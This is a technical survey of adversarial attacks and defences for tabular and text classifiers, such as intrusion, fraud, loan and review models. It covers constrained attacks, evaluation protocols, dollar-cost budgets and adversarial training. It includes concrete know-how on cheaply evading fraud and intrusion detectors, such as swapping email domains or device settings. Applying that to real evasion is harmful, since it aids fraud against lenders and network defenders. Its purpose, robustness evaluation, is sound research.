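Silva and colleagues attacked a network intrusion detector and set a categorical feature to values as high as 247,739. The feature, State, describes the state of a network connection, such as "reset". In a valid record, one of its one-hot columns holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. In the altered records, the average value in every State column was above 700. An ordinary success rate counts such records even though no real connection produces them.

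The detector was CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. It used two numbers (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical features (the protocol and the state). A tree only checks whether the value in a column exceeds a threshold, usually between 0 and 1, so 247,739 has the same effect as 1, and the trees processed each altered connection as if it were in every state at once.

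Silva and colleagues used HopSkipJump, an attack that comes from work on images and needs only the model's predicted classes. It changed the predicted class of 81.8% of 1,000 connections. They also ran a constrained version that rounds the byte count to a whole number and, for each categorical feature, sets the column with the highest value to 1 and the others to 0. That version changed the predicted class of 42.9%.

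Both figures understate the detector's weakness. The constrained version corrects a record only after the attack has finished, so it never searches among valid records. A2PM, an attack for tabular data that uses information about the data's distribution, changed 89.2% of the predictions with valid values. It took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump. Counting invalid records inflated HopSkipJump's success rate, but the rate was still lower than A2PM's.

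### What makes a record valid

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, divide the rules for valid records into four kinds:

- Some features are immutable. In a dataset of loans from the company Lending Club (LCLD), the attack may not alter 19 features that the lender controls.
- Each number has boundaries, such as the lowest and highest values in the training data.
- Each feature has a type. A count must be a whole number, and a categorical feature must take exactly one value.
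- Some features depend on each other. A borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total, and a web address that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

Checking one feature at a time misses combinations of values that are valid separately but impossible together. Silva and colleagues used a repair that guarantees one protocol and one state per connection but does not check that the two are compatible. It could produce a UDP connection that ended in a reset, although only TCP has resets. They leave rules about dependencies between features to future work.

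A record can also satisfy every rule and still be impossible for an attacker to produce. For example, a longer credit history is a valid value, but a borrower cannot edit the credit bureau's files. A tester therefore needs to know which records can exist and which of those the attacker could produce.

### Repairing or discarding invalid records

Repair is simple, but it can undo a successful attack. Suppose an attack on the loan application changes the purpose from [1, 0, 0, 0] to [0.6, 0, 0, 0.5], and this flips the classifier's prediction. Repair restores "car" and the original prediction, so the attack fails. The attack might have succeeded by changing the purpose fully to "business", but it stopped as soon as a mixture of the two purposes flipped the prediction. On the intrusion detector, repair reduced the misclassification rate under another image attack, Boundary Attack, from 68.8%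 to 9.4%.

The alternative is to discard invalid records. Suppose an attack flips the model's decision on 60 of 100 applications, but 25 of the altered records have several values in one field, 10 have a changed date of birth and 5 contain contradictions. Only 20 valid successes remain. The 40 discarded applications may still have valid adversarial examples, because the attack stopped searching when it found an invalid one.

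Silva and colleagues use a milder form of discarding, which gives less weight to records far from the original. This weighting reduced HopSkipJump's unconstrained rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. They also combine several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. Judged by the most effective attacks, the detector scored 73 ("robust") when they used only the unconstrained methods and 13 ("not robust") when they used the constrained methods and A2PM. They warn testers that discounting invalid records can make a weak detector look safe, as it did here.

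Their discount is also lenient towards category changes. It begins when the distance exceeds twice the number of categorical features plus an allowance for the numerical features. Each category change adds a distance of two, so an attack can change every categorical feature in a record without penalty. A typical successful attack by the constrained HopSkipJump had a distance of 4.0, which changing both the protocol and the state would give.

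### Building the rules into the search

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues compared architectures using CAA, an attack that applies the rules for possible changes as it searches. CAA first runs a gradient attack, CAPGD, and then uses a genetic search, MOEVA, where CAPGD fails.

CAPGD turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. Suppose the term of a loan must be 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total. The penalty is

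min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record with a term of 45 months and 12 open accounts out of 10 has a penalty of 9 + 2 = 11. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the sum of all penalties, so a change that raises the loss is worth little if it breaks a rule badly. The search works as follows:

1. It starts from the original record, and in a second run from a random point within the budget.
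2. It moves in the direction that raises the objective and pulls the record back if it has left the budget, which is a Euclidean distance. It then combines three quarters of this move with a quarter of the previous one.
3. It repairs any feature that an equation determines. If one column must equal another divided by a number of months, the attack recalculates it.
4. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving.

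CAPGD takes ten steps by default. MOEVA then runs for 100 generations and creates 100 altered records in each. An altered record counts as a success only if it obeys every rule, stays within the budget and makes the model give a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 20 pairings of dataset and model. CPGD, an earlier attack, uses the same penalties as CAPGD but reduces its step size on a fixed schedule.

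| Dataset and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only CPGD would have judged all five models robust. CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 pairings. On LCLD with RLN, CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA alone, because CAPGD had already changed the model's prediction for nearly every record.

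Simonetto and colleagues attack only the class that someone would want to escape: phishing addresses, bad loans, botnet traffic and patients who did not survive. This explains TabNet's clean accuracy of 0.0% on LCLD after adversarial training, since the model must have classified every bad loan as good.

The rules can also make a classifier look robust merely because they are hard to satisfy. CTU, the botnet dataset, has 360 of them. CAPGD had no effect on VIME when the attack had to obey all 360, but when Simonetto and colleagues kept only the 34 rules about packet size, it reduced the same model's accuracy from 95.1% to 0.0%. Some of the difference could be real robustness, because the full set of rules allows fewer changes, but MOEVA found valid adversarial examples for more than half of the same records while obeying every rule.

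Longer searches found more adversarial examples. RLN's accuracy on CTU was 94.0% after 100 generations of MOEVA, 24.1% after 200 and zero after 1,000. VIME's fell from 40.8% to 0.2%. RLN's apparent robustness on this dataset therefore came from stopping the search too early. TabTransformer and STG still had more than 95% accuracy after 1,000 generations, which is better evidence of robustness but not proof.

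Running MOEVA for more generations did not always strengthen the attack. On LCLD with TabTransformer, accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% with 100 generations to 10.5% with 1,000. MOEVA balances several goals and keeps a limited number of records, so it can discard a valid adversarial example it has already found. A tester can prevent this by saving every successful example when it is found.

CAA supports categorical features, but these results provide little information about them. The main tests allowed a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which is too small to switch a category. Only the largest distance that Simonetto and colleagues tried, 5.0, is large enough to allow a switch.

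### The same loans under three protocols

*FraudBench* measures how much the treatment of invalid records matters by keeping the data, model, attack and defence the same and changing only the protocol. Protocol A runs the attack without rules. Protocol B runs the same attack, then filters out invalid records. Protocol C enforces the rules at every step, either alone (C1) or with a mask that freezes features the attacker cannot control (C2).

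The benchmark's loan data come from Lending Club too. The most important rule links the monthly instalment to the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $10,500 without changing the instalment, the record is inconsistent. C1 recalculates the instalment after each step, here as $348.75, and the attack continues from the corrected record.

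The next table gives results for an undefended neural network, averaged over three runs. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.308 before the attack. A valid flip is a changed prediction on a record that obeys all the rules.

| Protocol | Score | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|
| A: no rules | 0.105 | 3.7 |
| B: filter afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 |
| C1: rules at every step | 0.105 | 2,071.0 |
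| C2: rules and mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 |

The attack seems to do almost no damage under protocol B, but an attack with the same budget produces hundreds of times as many valid flips under protocol C. The count under B was low because the attack seldom produced consistent loans, so we can learn almost nothing about the classifier from that count.

Freezing some features increased the number of valid flips. In C1, 73.2% of all flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, almost the same as in C2. The mask apparently removed changes that broke other rules without making the attack less effective. On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, the mask had the opposite effect. Enforcing the rules raised the count from 0 to 93.7, and freezing features reduced it to 4.3. *FraudBench* attributes the difference to whether the attacker can change the features that the model relies on.

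On IEEE-CIS, no altered payment passed the filter, yet protocol B reports a score of 0.433, exactly the score before the attack. An empty set of payments has no score, so the code presumably put the original payments back. If so, protocol B largely compares the models' ordinary performance. This may be why the two protocols ranked the models differently on IEEE-CIS under a second attack, which needs no gradients. The neural network came first and XGBoost last under protocol A, and the order was reversed under protocol B.

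The loan classifier was weak to begin with. It scored 0.308, and a random ranking would score about 0.20 because about 20% of the loans are bad. The result is strong evidence that the protocol matters, but it doesn't show how a good credit model would perform. Among the defences, adversarial training raised the score under C2 from 0.105 to 0.316, while clipping extreme numbers left it at 0.105.

None of the protocols with rules tests a change of category. The budget lets each position move by at most 0.1, so the original category keeps a value of at least 0.9 and the others reach at most 0.1. The correction then sets the highest position to 1, which always restores the original category. All the valid flips in C1 and C2 must therefore have come from changes to numbers. Testing category changes would require a budget that allows whole swaps, such as a limit on the number of features changed.

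### Whether a change of category can be imperceptible

A valid change may still be easy to notice. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five gradient attacks on 11 tabular datasets and four types of model, and measured both how often the attacks worked and how noticeable the changes were. Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, limit how far any single value may move. FGSM takes one step, BIM takes several, and PGD takes several from a random start. The other two, DeepFool and C&W, search for the smallest change that changes the model's prediction.

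The benchmark has four measures of imperceptibility:

- Proximity is the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered record.
- Sparsity is the number of columns that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered records that are outliers compared with the original data.
- Sensitivity divides each change by the column's standard deviation, so that a change counts for more in a column that seldom varies.

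DeepFool best balanced success and imperceptibility. FGSM, BIM and PGD succeeded often but produced records that stood out. On the Adult income-prediction dataset, nearly all of their altered records were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% of DeepFool's.

Only three of the datasets have categorical features, and most of the attacks barely changed those features. Against neural networks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W changed at most about 1% of the one-hot columns on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, whereas PGD changed about half. He et al. take this as a sign that PGD can handle categorical features.

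The Adult dataset has eight categorical features, encoded as 99 one-hot columns. Switching one category changes two columns, so a valid record can differ from the original in at most 16 columns, or 16%. An attack that changes half of the columns must therefore produce invalid records. The random start is a likely cause. It moves every column slightly up or down, and if the attack then resets negative values to 0, about half of the columns that began at 0 end up slightly above it. The share of changed columns would then be close to 50% on any dataset, which matches the benchmark's results.

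Even for valid swaps, two of the four measures hardly distinguish one category from another, because proximity is always √2 and sparsity is always two columns. Sensitivity varies because the standard deviation of a one-hot column depends on how common the category is. If 50% of loans are for cars, 30% for education and 1% for business, switching from "car" to "education" scores 4.2 and switching to "business" scores 12.1. Deviation can also detect a rare combination of common values, such as a retired applicant who lives with family and wants a loan for education.

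These two measures show whether a record looks unusual, not whether anyone would notice the change. A clerk who has the original application sees at once that "car" has become "business", but a clerk who has only the altered one sees an ordinary business loan. For a category, "imperceptible" can therefore only mean that the altered record looks plausible to someone who has never seen the original. Simonetto and colleagues note that nobody had checked the proposed definitions of imperceptibility for tabular data against human judgement or compared them with each other.

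The benchmark's combined score makes the problem worse. It is the harmonic mean of the four measures, and lower is better. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest value, so one excellent result can hide three bad ones. For example, an attack that scores 0.01 on one measure and 0.9 on the other three gets about 0.04.

### Putting a price on each change

An attacker may care less about whether a change is noticeable than about what it costs. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, therefore replace the count of changes with a sum of money. Each feature has a cost matrix C, in which the entry for categories j and k is the price of changing j into k. The cost of an altered record is the sum over its features:

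c(x, x′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), with c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The budget ε is now in dollars. An impossible change has an infinite price, so the same matrix can encode both which changes are possible and what they cost, although it can't encode rules that link two features. Counting changed features is the special case where every change costs $1.

The price of a change can depend on its direction. In a dataset of fraudulent applications to a bank (BAF), switching from a paid email address to a free one costs $0.10, and the reverse costs $10. In IEEE-CIS, a fraudster can get an address at one provider for $0.12, but an address at another requires a $50 internet subscription, and some domains no longer accept new users.

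Ranking models by the price of evading them can reverse a ranking by the number of changes needed. Suppose two hypothetical models both detect a fraudulent bank application. The cheapest way to evade model A, which also needs the fewest changes, is to alter the stated income, which requires a fake payslip for $10. Evading model B requires changing the operating system, a session setting and the type of email address, at $0.10 each. Model B is therefore more robust by number of changes but less robust by price. The prices come from Kireev and colleagues.

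| | Changes needed | Cost | Budget of 2 changes | Budget of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | $10.00 | fails | withstands |
| Model B | 3 | $0.30 | withstands | fails |

Model B is three times as robust as model A by count, but getting past model A costs 33 times as much. A fraudster who submits hundreds of applications would care about the difference in cost.

Limiting the price list to ways of falsifying a record also ensures that the changes don't alter the correct answer. A fraudster who buys a fake payslip is still committing fraud, whereas an applicant who really becomes unemployed may deserve a different decision.

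The method depends on accurate prices. Kireev and colleagues took some prices from online shops and estimated others, and they acknowledge that prices fluctuate. They also leave open what happens if the cost model is wrong. Adding up the prices of individual changes may overstate the total cost, because one piece of software can probably change several device settings at once, and a fraudster may use the same email address for many applications. A model would then look more expensive to attack than it is.

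### Training against a budget in dollars

Kireev and colleagues used such budgets to train classifiers as well as to test them. Adversarial training requires a new attack on every record in every round. Their exact search takes one to ten seconds per record, so a single pass over 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days. For training, they replaced the exact search with a faster gradient attack called Cat-PGD.

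During training, Cat-PGD lets a feature be a mixture of categories, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The cost of a mixture is the weighted average of the prices. With a budget of $10, the attack can move 20% of the weight to an email provider that costs $50, although a real attacker can't buy part of an email address. After each gradient step, the attack alternates between restoring valid weights and bringing the cost back within the budget until the record satisfies both constraints.

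Cat-PGD searches over mixtures that include every real change the budget allows, along with many impossible ones. Training may therefore protect against attacks that cannot happen. An earlier method did not require the mixture weights to add up to 1, and its models had lower accuracy both with and without an attack.

On IEEE-CIS, accuracy under attack dropped steeply as the budget rose to $1, because most of the cheap changes become affordable by that point. It then stayed level until the attacker could afford more expensive email addresses, when it fell again. Testing at only one budget between the two drops would not have shown either of them.

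Trees have no useful gradients, so this kind of training does not work on them directly. Kireev and colleagues instead train a neural network, take the embeddings from its first layer and give them to the trees as input. They call these universal robust embeddings and produce them in three steps:

1. They alternate between training the network's other layers on unaltered records and training the embeddings on attacked records. This puts the robustness into the embeddings, the only part that the trees will use.
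2. They merge embeddings that lie very close together and replace each group with its average. Without this step, a tree could still separate two almost identical embeddings and treat the categories differently.
3. They train ordinary tree models on the merged embeddings, with standard software and no further attacks.

If two email providers share an embedding, switching between them has no effect on any tree. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two tree models, a random forest and LightGBM, before and after an attack. Credit is a dataset of simulated card payments.

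| Dataset and budget | Model | Ordinary input | Robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6 → 48.0 | 81.0 → 81.0 |
| | LightGBM | 81.2 → 53.9 | 79.3 → 78.5 |
| BAF, $1 | Random forest | 72.3 → 42.8 | 65.8 → 65.8 |
| | LightGBM | 74.1 → 49.2 | 68.1 → 67.5 |
| Credit, $100 | Random forest | 78.0 → 55.2 | 73.4 → 66.7 |
| | LightGBM | 83.1 → 69.9 | 79.6 → 72.5 |

On IEEE-CIS, the defence raised LightGBM's accuracy under attack by almost 25 points and lowered its accuracy without an attack by two. On Credit, the gain was less than three points and the loss more than three, so the defence would help there only if attacks were common. Half of the records in each dataset are fraudulent, and the attacker alters only those. Accuracy on legitimate records therefore stays the same under attack, and an overall accuracy near 50% can mean that the model misses almost every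 fraud.

The random forest has the same accuracy before and after the attack on IEEE-CIS and BAF. The simplest explanation is that merging hid nearly every change within the attacker's budget, so the trees ignored the differences that a fraudster can fake. The loss in clean accuracy, 6.5 points on BAF, comes from ignoring information that is useful when there is no attack. A tester could check how much the embeddings add by comparing them with a forest trained without the features that the attacker can change. If that forest did equally well, the simpler method would be enough.

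### Synonym lists

In text, a list of synonyms determines which changes are possible. It works like a cost matrix in which replacing a word with a listed synonym costs 1 and any other replacement has infinite cost. The list also makes the search much smaller. If ten words of a review have five synonyms each, a budget of two allows 50 single changes and 1,125 pairs, few enough to try them all.

A list of permitted replacements can contain words that are not synonyms. Many lists come from embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Opposites often do, since a film can be called "good" or "bad" in the same sentence. This may be why "bad" was among the permitted replacements for "good" in the tests of Xu and colleagues.

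A replacement can also be right in one sentence and wrong in another. "Inexpensive" is a fair substitute for "cheap" in "cheap tickets" but not in "cheap jokes". A fixed list doesn't account for this difference, so some tests also check the grammar or the similarity between whole sentences. A grammar check would not catch this error, because "inexpensive jokes" is grammatical.

Small shifts in meaning can add up. An attack might replace "excellent" with "good", then "good" with "decent", then "decent" with "passable". Each step is defensible, but "passable" no longer expresses the opinion that "excellent" did. Choosing every replacement from the original word's list prevents such chains, but an attack can still weaken five different words of praise in one review, and a reader might then reasonably call the review lukewarm.

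Lists also leave out changes that a real attacker would make. A spammer can misspell a word, add a sentence or rewrite the whole message. A synonym attack only replaces words with synonyms, so a classifier that withstands it may still be easy to fool.

With text, testers can check directly whether an altered example still deserves its original label. They can show altered film reviews to readers who have not seen the originals, ask whether each one is favourable, and count an attack as successful only if the readers still choose the original label. Most tables do not allow this check. For example, nobody can tell from an altered loan application whether the applicant would have repaid.

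## Testing a defence

A defence alters a classifier or its training so that fewer of the allowed changes flip its answer. Researchers test a defence by attacking the classifier with and without it and comparing the attack success rates. If the rate is lower with the defence, the defence may have removed adversarial examples, or it may only have made them harder for that attack to find. In the second case, a different attack can still find them.

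### Adversarial training with PCAA

In adversarial training, an attack alters each batch of training records, and the model's weights are then adjusted so that it classifies the altered records correctly. Slow searches are impractical because the attack has to run on every batch. The greedy attack GA would take about 21 days to make one pass through the 120,000 training articles of AG's News if it processed them one at a time.

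Xu and colleagues use PCAA instead, their attack that searches over probabilities for each category, because it can process a whole batch at once. They call the defence probabilistic adversarial training (PAdvT). With θ for the model's weights and p_i for the probability that feature i keeps its category, the goal is

min over θ, max over π: expected loss of f(x′; θ) − λ · max(Σ −log p_i − ζ, 0)

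The inner maximisation is PCAA, which looks for probabilities π that produce a high loss. The outer minimisation trains the model against them. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. PCAA finds a set of probabilities for each record in the batch.
2. The training code draws several altered records from those probabilities.
3. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the altered records.
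4. The penalty λ rises if the probabilities exceeded the limit ζ on average, and falls if they stayed below it.

The paper's description lists a clean model among the inputs but begins training from "a pre-trained robust model". If the starting model was already robust, the results are partly due to whatever made it robust.

*DeepTrust* (2025), a defence for Android malware detectors, reduces computation in another way. It uses only yes-or-no features and adapts a fast form of adversarial training from work on images. The training code starts with no features flipped and accumulates flips as training proceeds, so it does not have to restart the search each time.

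### Gains and costs on news articles

The table shows the percentage of all AG's News test articles that a character-based CNN got wrong. TRADES is another defence that Xu and colleagues adapted from images to categorical data. It trains the model on the original records and adds a penalty when an attack changes its output. The number after "TRADES" is the weight of that penalty.

| Training | No attack | SA | GSA | GA | GGA | PCAA | HotFlip |
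|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.70 | 83.09 | 79.28 | 74.43 | 67.53 | 80.75 | 79.72 |
| HotFlip | 13.99 | 64.28 | 62.41 | 60.51 | 58.33 | 63.47 | 60.07 |
| PAdvT | 14.62 | 50.65 | 47.14 | 44.71 | 42.18 | 49.50 | 45.38 |
| TRADES, 1 | 13.89 | 51.32 | 48.45 | 45.98 | 43.17 | 50.83 | 46.21 |
| TRADES, 5 | 14.31 | 50.89 | 47.66 | 45.12 | 42.31 | 49.76 | 45.57 |

The budget was probably four changes per article, since the results match those in the attack comparison. PAdvT lowered the error under SA, the strongest attack in the table, from 83.09% to 50.65%. Of the answers each model got right before the attack, SA flipped 81.5% without the defence and 42.2% with it.

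PAdvT also raised the error on unaltered articles from 8.70% to 14.62%. It therefore adds about 5.9 mistakes per 100 unaltered articles, while preventing about 32.4 per 100 attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence is worth using only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the articles.

PAdvT has a lower error than HotFlip training whichever attack is used. Even under HotFlip, the attack used in HotFlip training, PAdvT's error was 45.38%, compared with 60.07% for HotFlip training. TRADES with a weight of 1 also has a lower error than HotFlip training, both under every attack and on unaltered articles. Compared with PAdvT, TRADES makes slightly fewer mistakes on unaltered articles, but its error is up to 1.3 points higher under attack.

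Xu and colleagues propose PAdvT for categorical data in general but tested it only on text. They left out IPS and Splice as too small, although they list 242,467 records for IPS. AG's News is the closest substitute for tabular data, because similar-looking characters, like event types, are not interchangeable. Xu and colleagues did not test whether PAdvT would protect an intrusion detector with 1,103 event types.

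### Training on mixtures of synonyms

On film reviews, the strongest rival to PAdvT is ASCC, a defence designed for text. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. Each word has a list of permitted synonyms, each with an embedding, and ASCC trains the model on weighted averages of these embeddings. The possible averages form the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

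Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 1), "fine" (3, 1) and "great" (1, 3). Their convex hull is a triangle with area 2. An earlier defence used the smallest box around the synonyms, which has area 4 and includes points such as (3, 3), far from any of the three words. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and the unnecessary space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model trained on the whole box has to resist many changes that cannot occur.

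Most points in the hull are not words. ASCC therefore penalises the entropy of the weights, which is high when several synonyms share the weight. The entropy is 0.69 for an equal mixture of two words and 0.20 for a mixture of 95% and 5%. The penalty pushes the training examples towards single words. Another term keeps the model's outputs for the original and altered text close together.

ASCC also trains the embeddings, and much of the protection comes from them. Dong and colleagues put ASCC's embeddings into an LSTM, froze them, and trained the rest of the network normally. The LSTM's accuracy under a genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. The full defence lowered an LSTM's clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.5%. For BERT, a larger language model, it raised accuracy under the same attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

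The method does not limit how many words may change. With good synonym lists this is reasonable, since a review should keep its label even if every word is replaced by a synonym. In a table where any category may replace any other, the same training would let the attack turn any loan application into any other, and the model could not learn to tell them apart. PAdvT avoids this by using ζ to limit the changes.

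### Rankings that depend on the attack

Xu and colleagues compared the defences on IMDB with four attacks. The table gives error rates in per cent for the LSTM.

| Training | No attack | Genetic | SA | GSA | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.50 | 92.62 | 94.86 | 91.61 | 92.26 |
| HotFlip | 17.37 | 50.63 | 75.24 | 67.96 | 68.08 |
| ASCC | 17.76 | 20.05 | 34.67 | 33.46 | 33.97 |
| PAdvT | 18.57 | 22.32 | 37.30 | 35.60 | 33.90 |

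ASCC's error rate under SA is 34.67%, lower than PAdvT's 37.30%, but the two are level under PCAA. PAdvT was trained on PCAA, so its PCAA result is the least informative about other attackers. PCAA produced a slightly higher error rate than GSA on the other three models but a rate 1.7 points lower on PAdvT, as one would expect if PAdvT had learned to resist PCAA in particular.

That explanation rests on a single figure, and the paper contradicts it elsewhere. PAdvT's error rates on the same data with an LSTM appear in three of its tables:

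| Experiment | No attack | Genetic | SA | GSA | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of defences | 18.57 | 22.32 | 37.30 | 35.60 | 33.90 |
| Effect of adding unaltered reviews | 18.57 | 26.01 | 37.30 | 35.60 | 35.46 |
| Effect of the training budget (ζ = 0.4) | 18.4 | 26.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 36.9 |

The first two rows are identical without an attack and under the two search attacks, but differ by 3.7 points under the genetic attack and 1.6 under PCAA. The reported confidence intervals are about 0.1 points, so variation between runs would not explain these differences. If ASCC's result under PCAA is 35.46% rather than 33.90%, ASCC leads there too, and the sign that PAdvT had specialised almost disappears. The CNN results show the same discrepancy. ASCC is therefore probably the slightly better defence on these reviews.

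Dong and colleagues report a much larger reversal. They attacked defended CNNs with a genetic search and with PWWS, which ranks words by importance and replaces them greedily. The CNN trained with HotFlip had an accuracy of 51.2% under the genetic attack and 74.1% under PWWS. The CNN trained on boxes around the synonyms had 75.0% and 69.5%, so a researcher who ran only PWWS would have preferred HotFlip training. Since accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the lower figure for each model matters most, and on that measure the box defence is better, with 69.5% against 51.2%.

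The choice of attack also affects how researchers tune a defence. When Dong and colleagues raised the weight of ASCC's entropy penalty from 0 to 15, the CNN's accuracy under PWWS rose from 61.6% to 78.3%. Under the genetic attack, it peaked at 78.2% with a weight of 10, then fell to 76.1%. They chose 10, but someone who tested only with PWWS would have chosen 15.

A rival defence may also do badly because of how researchers reimplemented it. Under a genetic attack, the LSTM trained with HotFlip had an error of 27.5% in Dong and colleagues' tests and 50.63% in Xu and colleagues' tests. The errors for ASCC were similar, at 21.0% and 20.05%. Other conditions differed too, since even the undefended CNN had an error of 93.0% in one paper and 65.68% in the other. A new defence's lead over an old one may therefore shrink if someone tunes the old one more carefully.

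### The training budget

A larger training budget usually gives more robustness and lower clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained PAdvT on IMDB with four values of ζ and measured the error rates in per cent:

| ζ | LSTM, no attack | LSTM, SA | CNN, no attack | CNN, SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.1 | 41.3 | 16.9 | 43.5 |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 39.9 | 17.3 | 41.3 |
| 0.32 | 17.9 | 38.7 | 18.1 | 38.3 |
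| 0.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 18.6 | 36.2 |

They conclude that every attack becomes less successful as ζ grows. The one exception is the CNN's error under the genetic attack, which rose from 29.6% to 32.7% between the two smallest values. The errors under SA were still falling at 0.4, the largest value tested, so a larger ζ might have protected the models better while lowering clean accuracy further.

Even the largest of these values allows few changes. The chance that a draw changes nothing is the product of all the p_i, which is at least e^(−ζ) if the sum of −log p_i is at most ζ. At ζ = 0.4, at least 67% of draws would therefore leave the review unaltered.

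The real training examples probably differed more from the originals, because the limit is only a penalty and the Gumbel-softmax draws can mix several words. Still, the calculation may explain why adding unaltered reviews to the training made little difference. Adding them lowered the LSTM's clean error from 18.57% to 18.27% and raised its error under SA from 37.30% to 37.67%.

A large training budget does not make up for a weak search. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-based classifier on AG's News articles in which HotFlip had changed 20% of the characters, then tested it against an attack limited to changing 10%. To save time in training, they computed the gradient once and made all the changes together. The test attack used beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and recomputes the gradient after each change.

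Training lowered the test attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. The rate fell only to 87.43% when training used adversarial noise in the character embeddings instead of real character changes, and only to 95.63% when it used random character changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the test attack's stronger search. Their model's error on clean data fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%, whereas HotFlip training in Xu and colleagues' experiment raised it by more than five percentage points. The effect on clean accuracy therefore depends on the details of training as well as on the attack used.

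A defence also needs testing beyond its training budget, because an attacker may exceed it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* trains its defences with a maximum distance of 0.3 and attacks them with 0.5, on the assumption that the attacker may have the larger budget. Testing at 0.3 as well would show how much of the remaining error comes from the extra distance. For PAdvT, a tester could try every budget from one change to about ten. A sudden rise in errors just beyond four changes would mean that the defence protects only against a narrow range of attackers.

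### Penalising sensitivity instead of attacking

A model can also become more robust without any attack during training. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) describes a simple version, input gradient regularisation, which minimises

loss + λ · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖

The second term makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. Adversarial training has a similar smoothing effect, but indirectly, through the altered examples.

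A small gradient at the original record is weak evidence of robustness when the nearest possible input differs by a whole category. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a measure, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG). It covers how strongly the output depends on each feature and the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, both of which affect robustness. They also use it as a penalty in training to keep the model from relying too heavily on any single feature.

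The first half of the name refers to a standard method for dividing a prediction among the features. *Robusta* (2021), a method for selecting features, gives the formula for feature j as

IG_j = (x̄_j − x_j) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(x + α(x̄ − x))/∂x_j dα

Here x is the record and x̄ is a reference input. The method adds up the gradient for feature j along the straight line from x to x̄, then multiplies the sum by the distance between x and x̄ in feature j. A smoothed gradient is an average over slightly altered copies of the input, so it depends less on irregularities at a single point.

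The integral can reveal combinations that an ordinary gradient misses. For example, a simplified loan classifier might again have the confidence 0.2 + 0.5ab, where a is 1 for a lodger and b is 1 for a business loan. For a tenant who wants a car loan, a and b are both 0, so both gradients are zero. Along the straight line from this applicant to a lodger with a business loan, a and b rise together, and each feature receives an integrated gradient of 0.25. These add up to the full 0.5 rise in confidence.

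In tests on categorical datasets from several fields, Zhou and colleagues found that their penalty beat the best existing robust training methods by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average in adversarial accuracy, especially on data with many features. A 0.4% gain could disappear with a different sample of records, but a 12.2% gain would matter in practice. Suppressing single features suits a dataset such as IPS, where one event had far more influence than the other 19. It could also reduce accuracy there if that event is the best evidence of an urgent threat.

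### Blocking the search without removing adversarial examples

A trivial change to a classifier can make many attacks fail without removing any adversarial examples. In the earlier loan example, the model's confidence in "will default" was 0.20 for the original application. The model computes this confidence from a raw score s as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so 0.20 corresponds to a score of −1.39. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, this score becomes −139 and the confidence falls to about 10⁻⁶⁰. Every score keeps its sign, so no prediction changes.

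An attacker who sees confidences to four decimal places now gets 0.0000 for all nine single changes and cannot rank them. The gradient of the confidence is also almost zero. But the model still predicts "will default" for a lodger who wants a business loan, now with a confidence of nearly 1. Adversarial accuracy rises under attacks that depend on confidences or gradients, while true robust accuracy stays the same. Dividing the scores by 100 would make the attacks work again.

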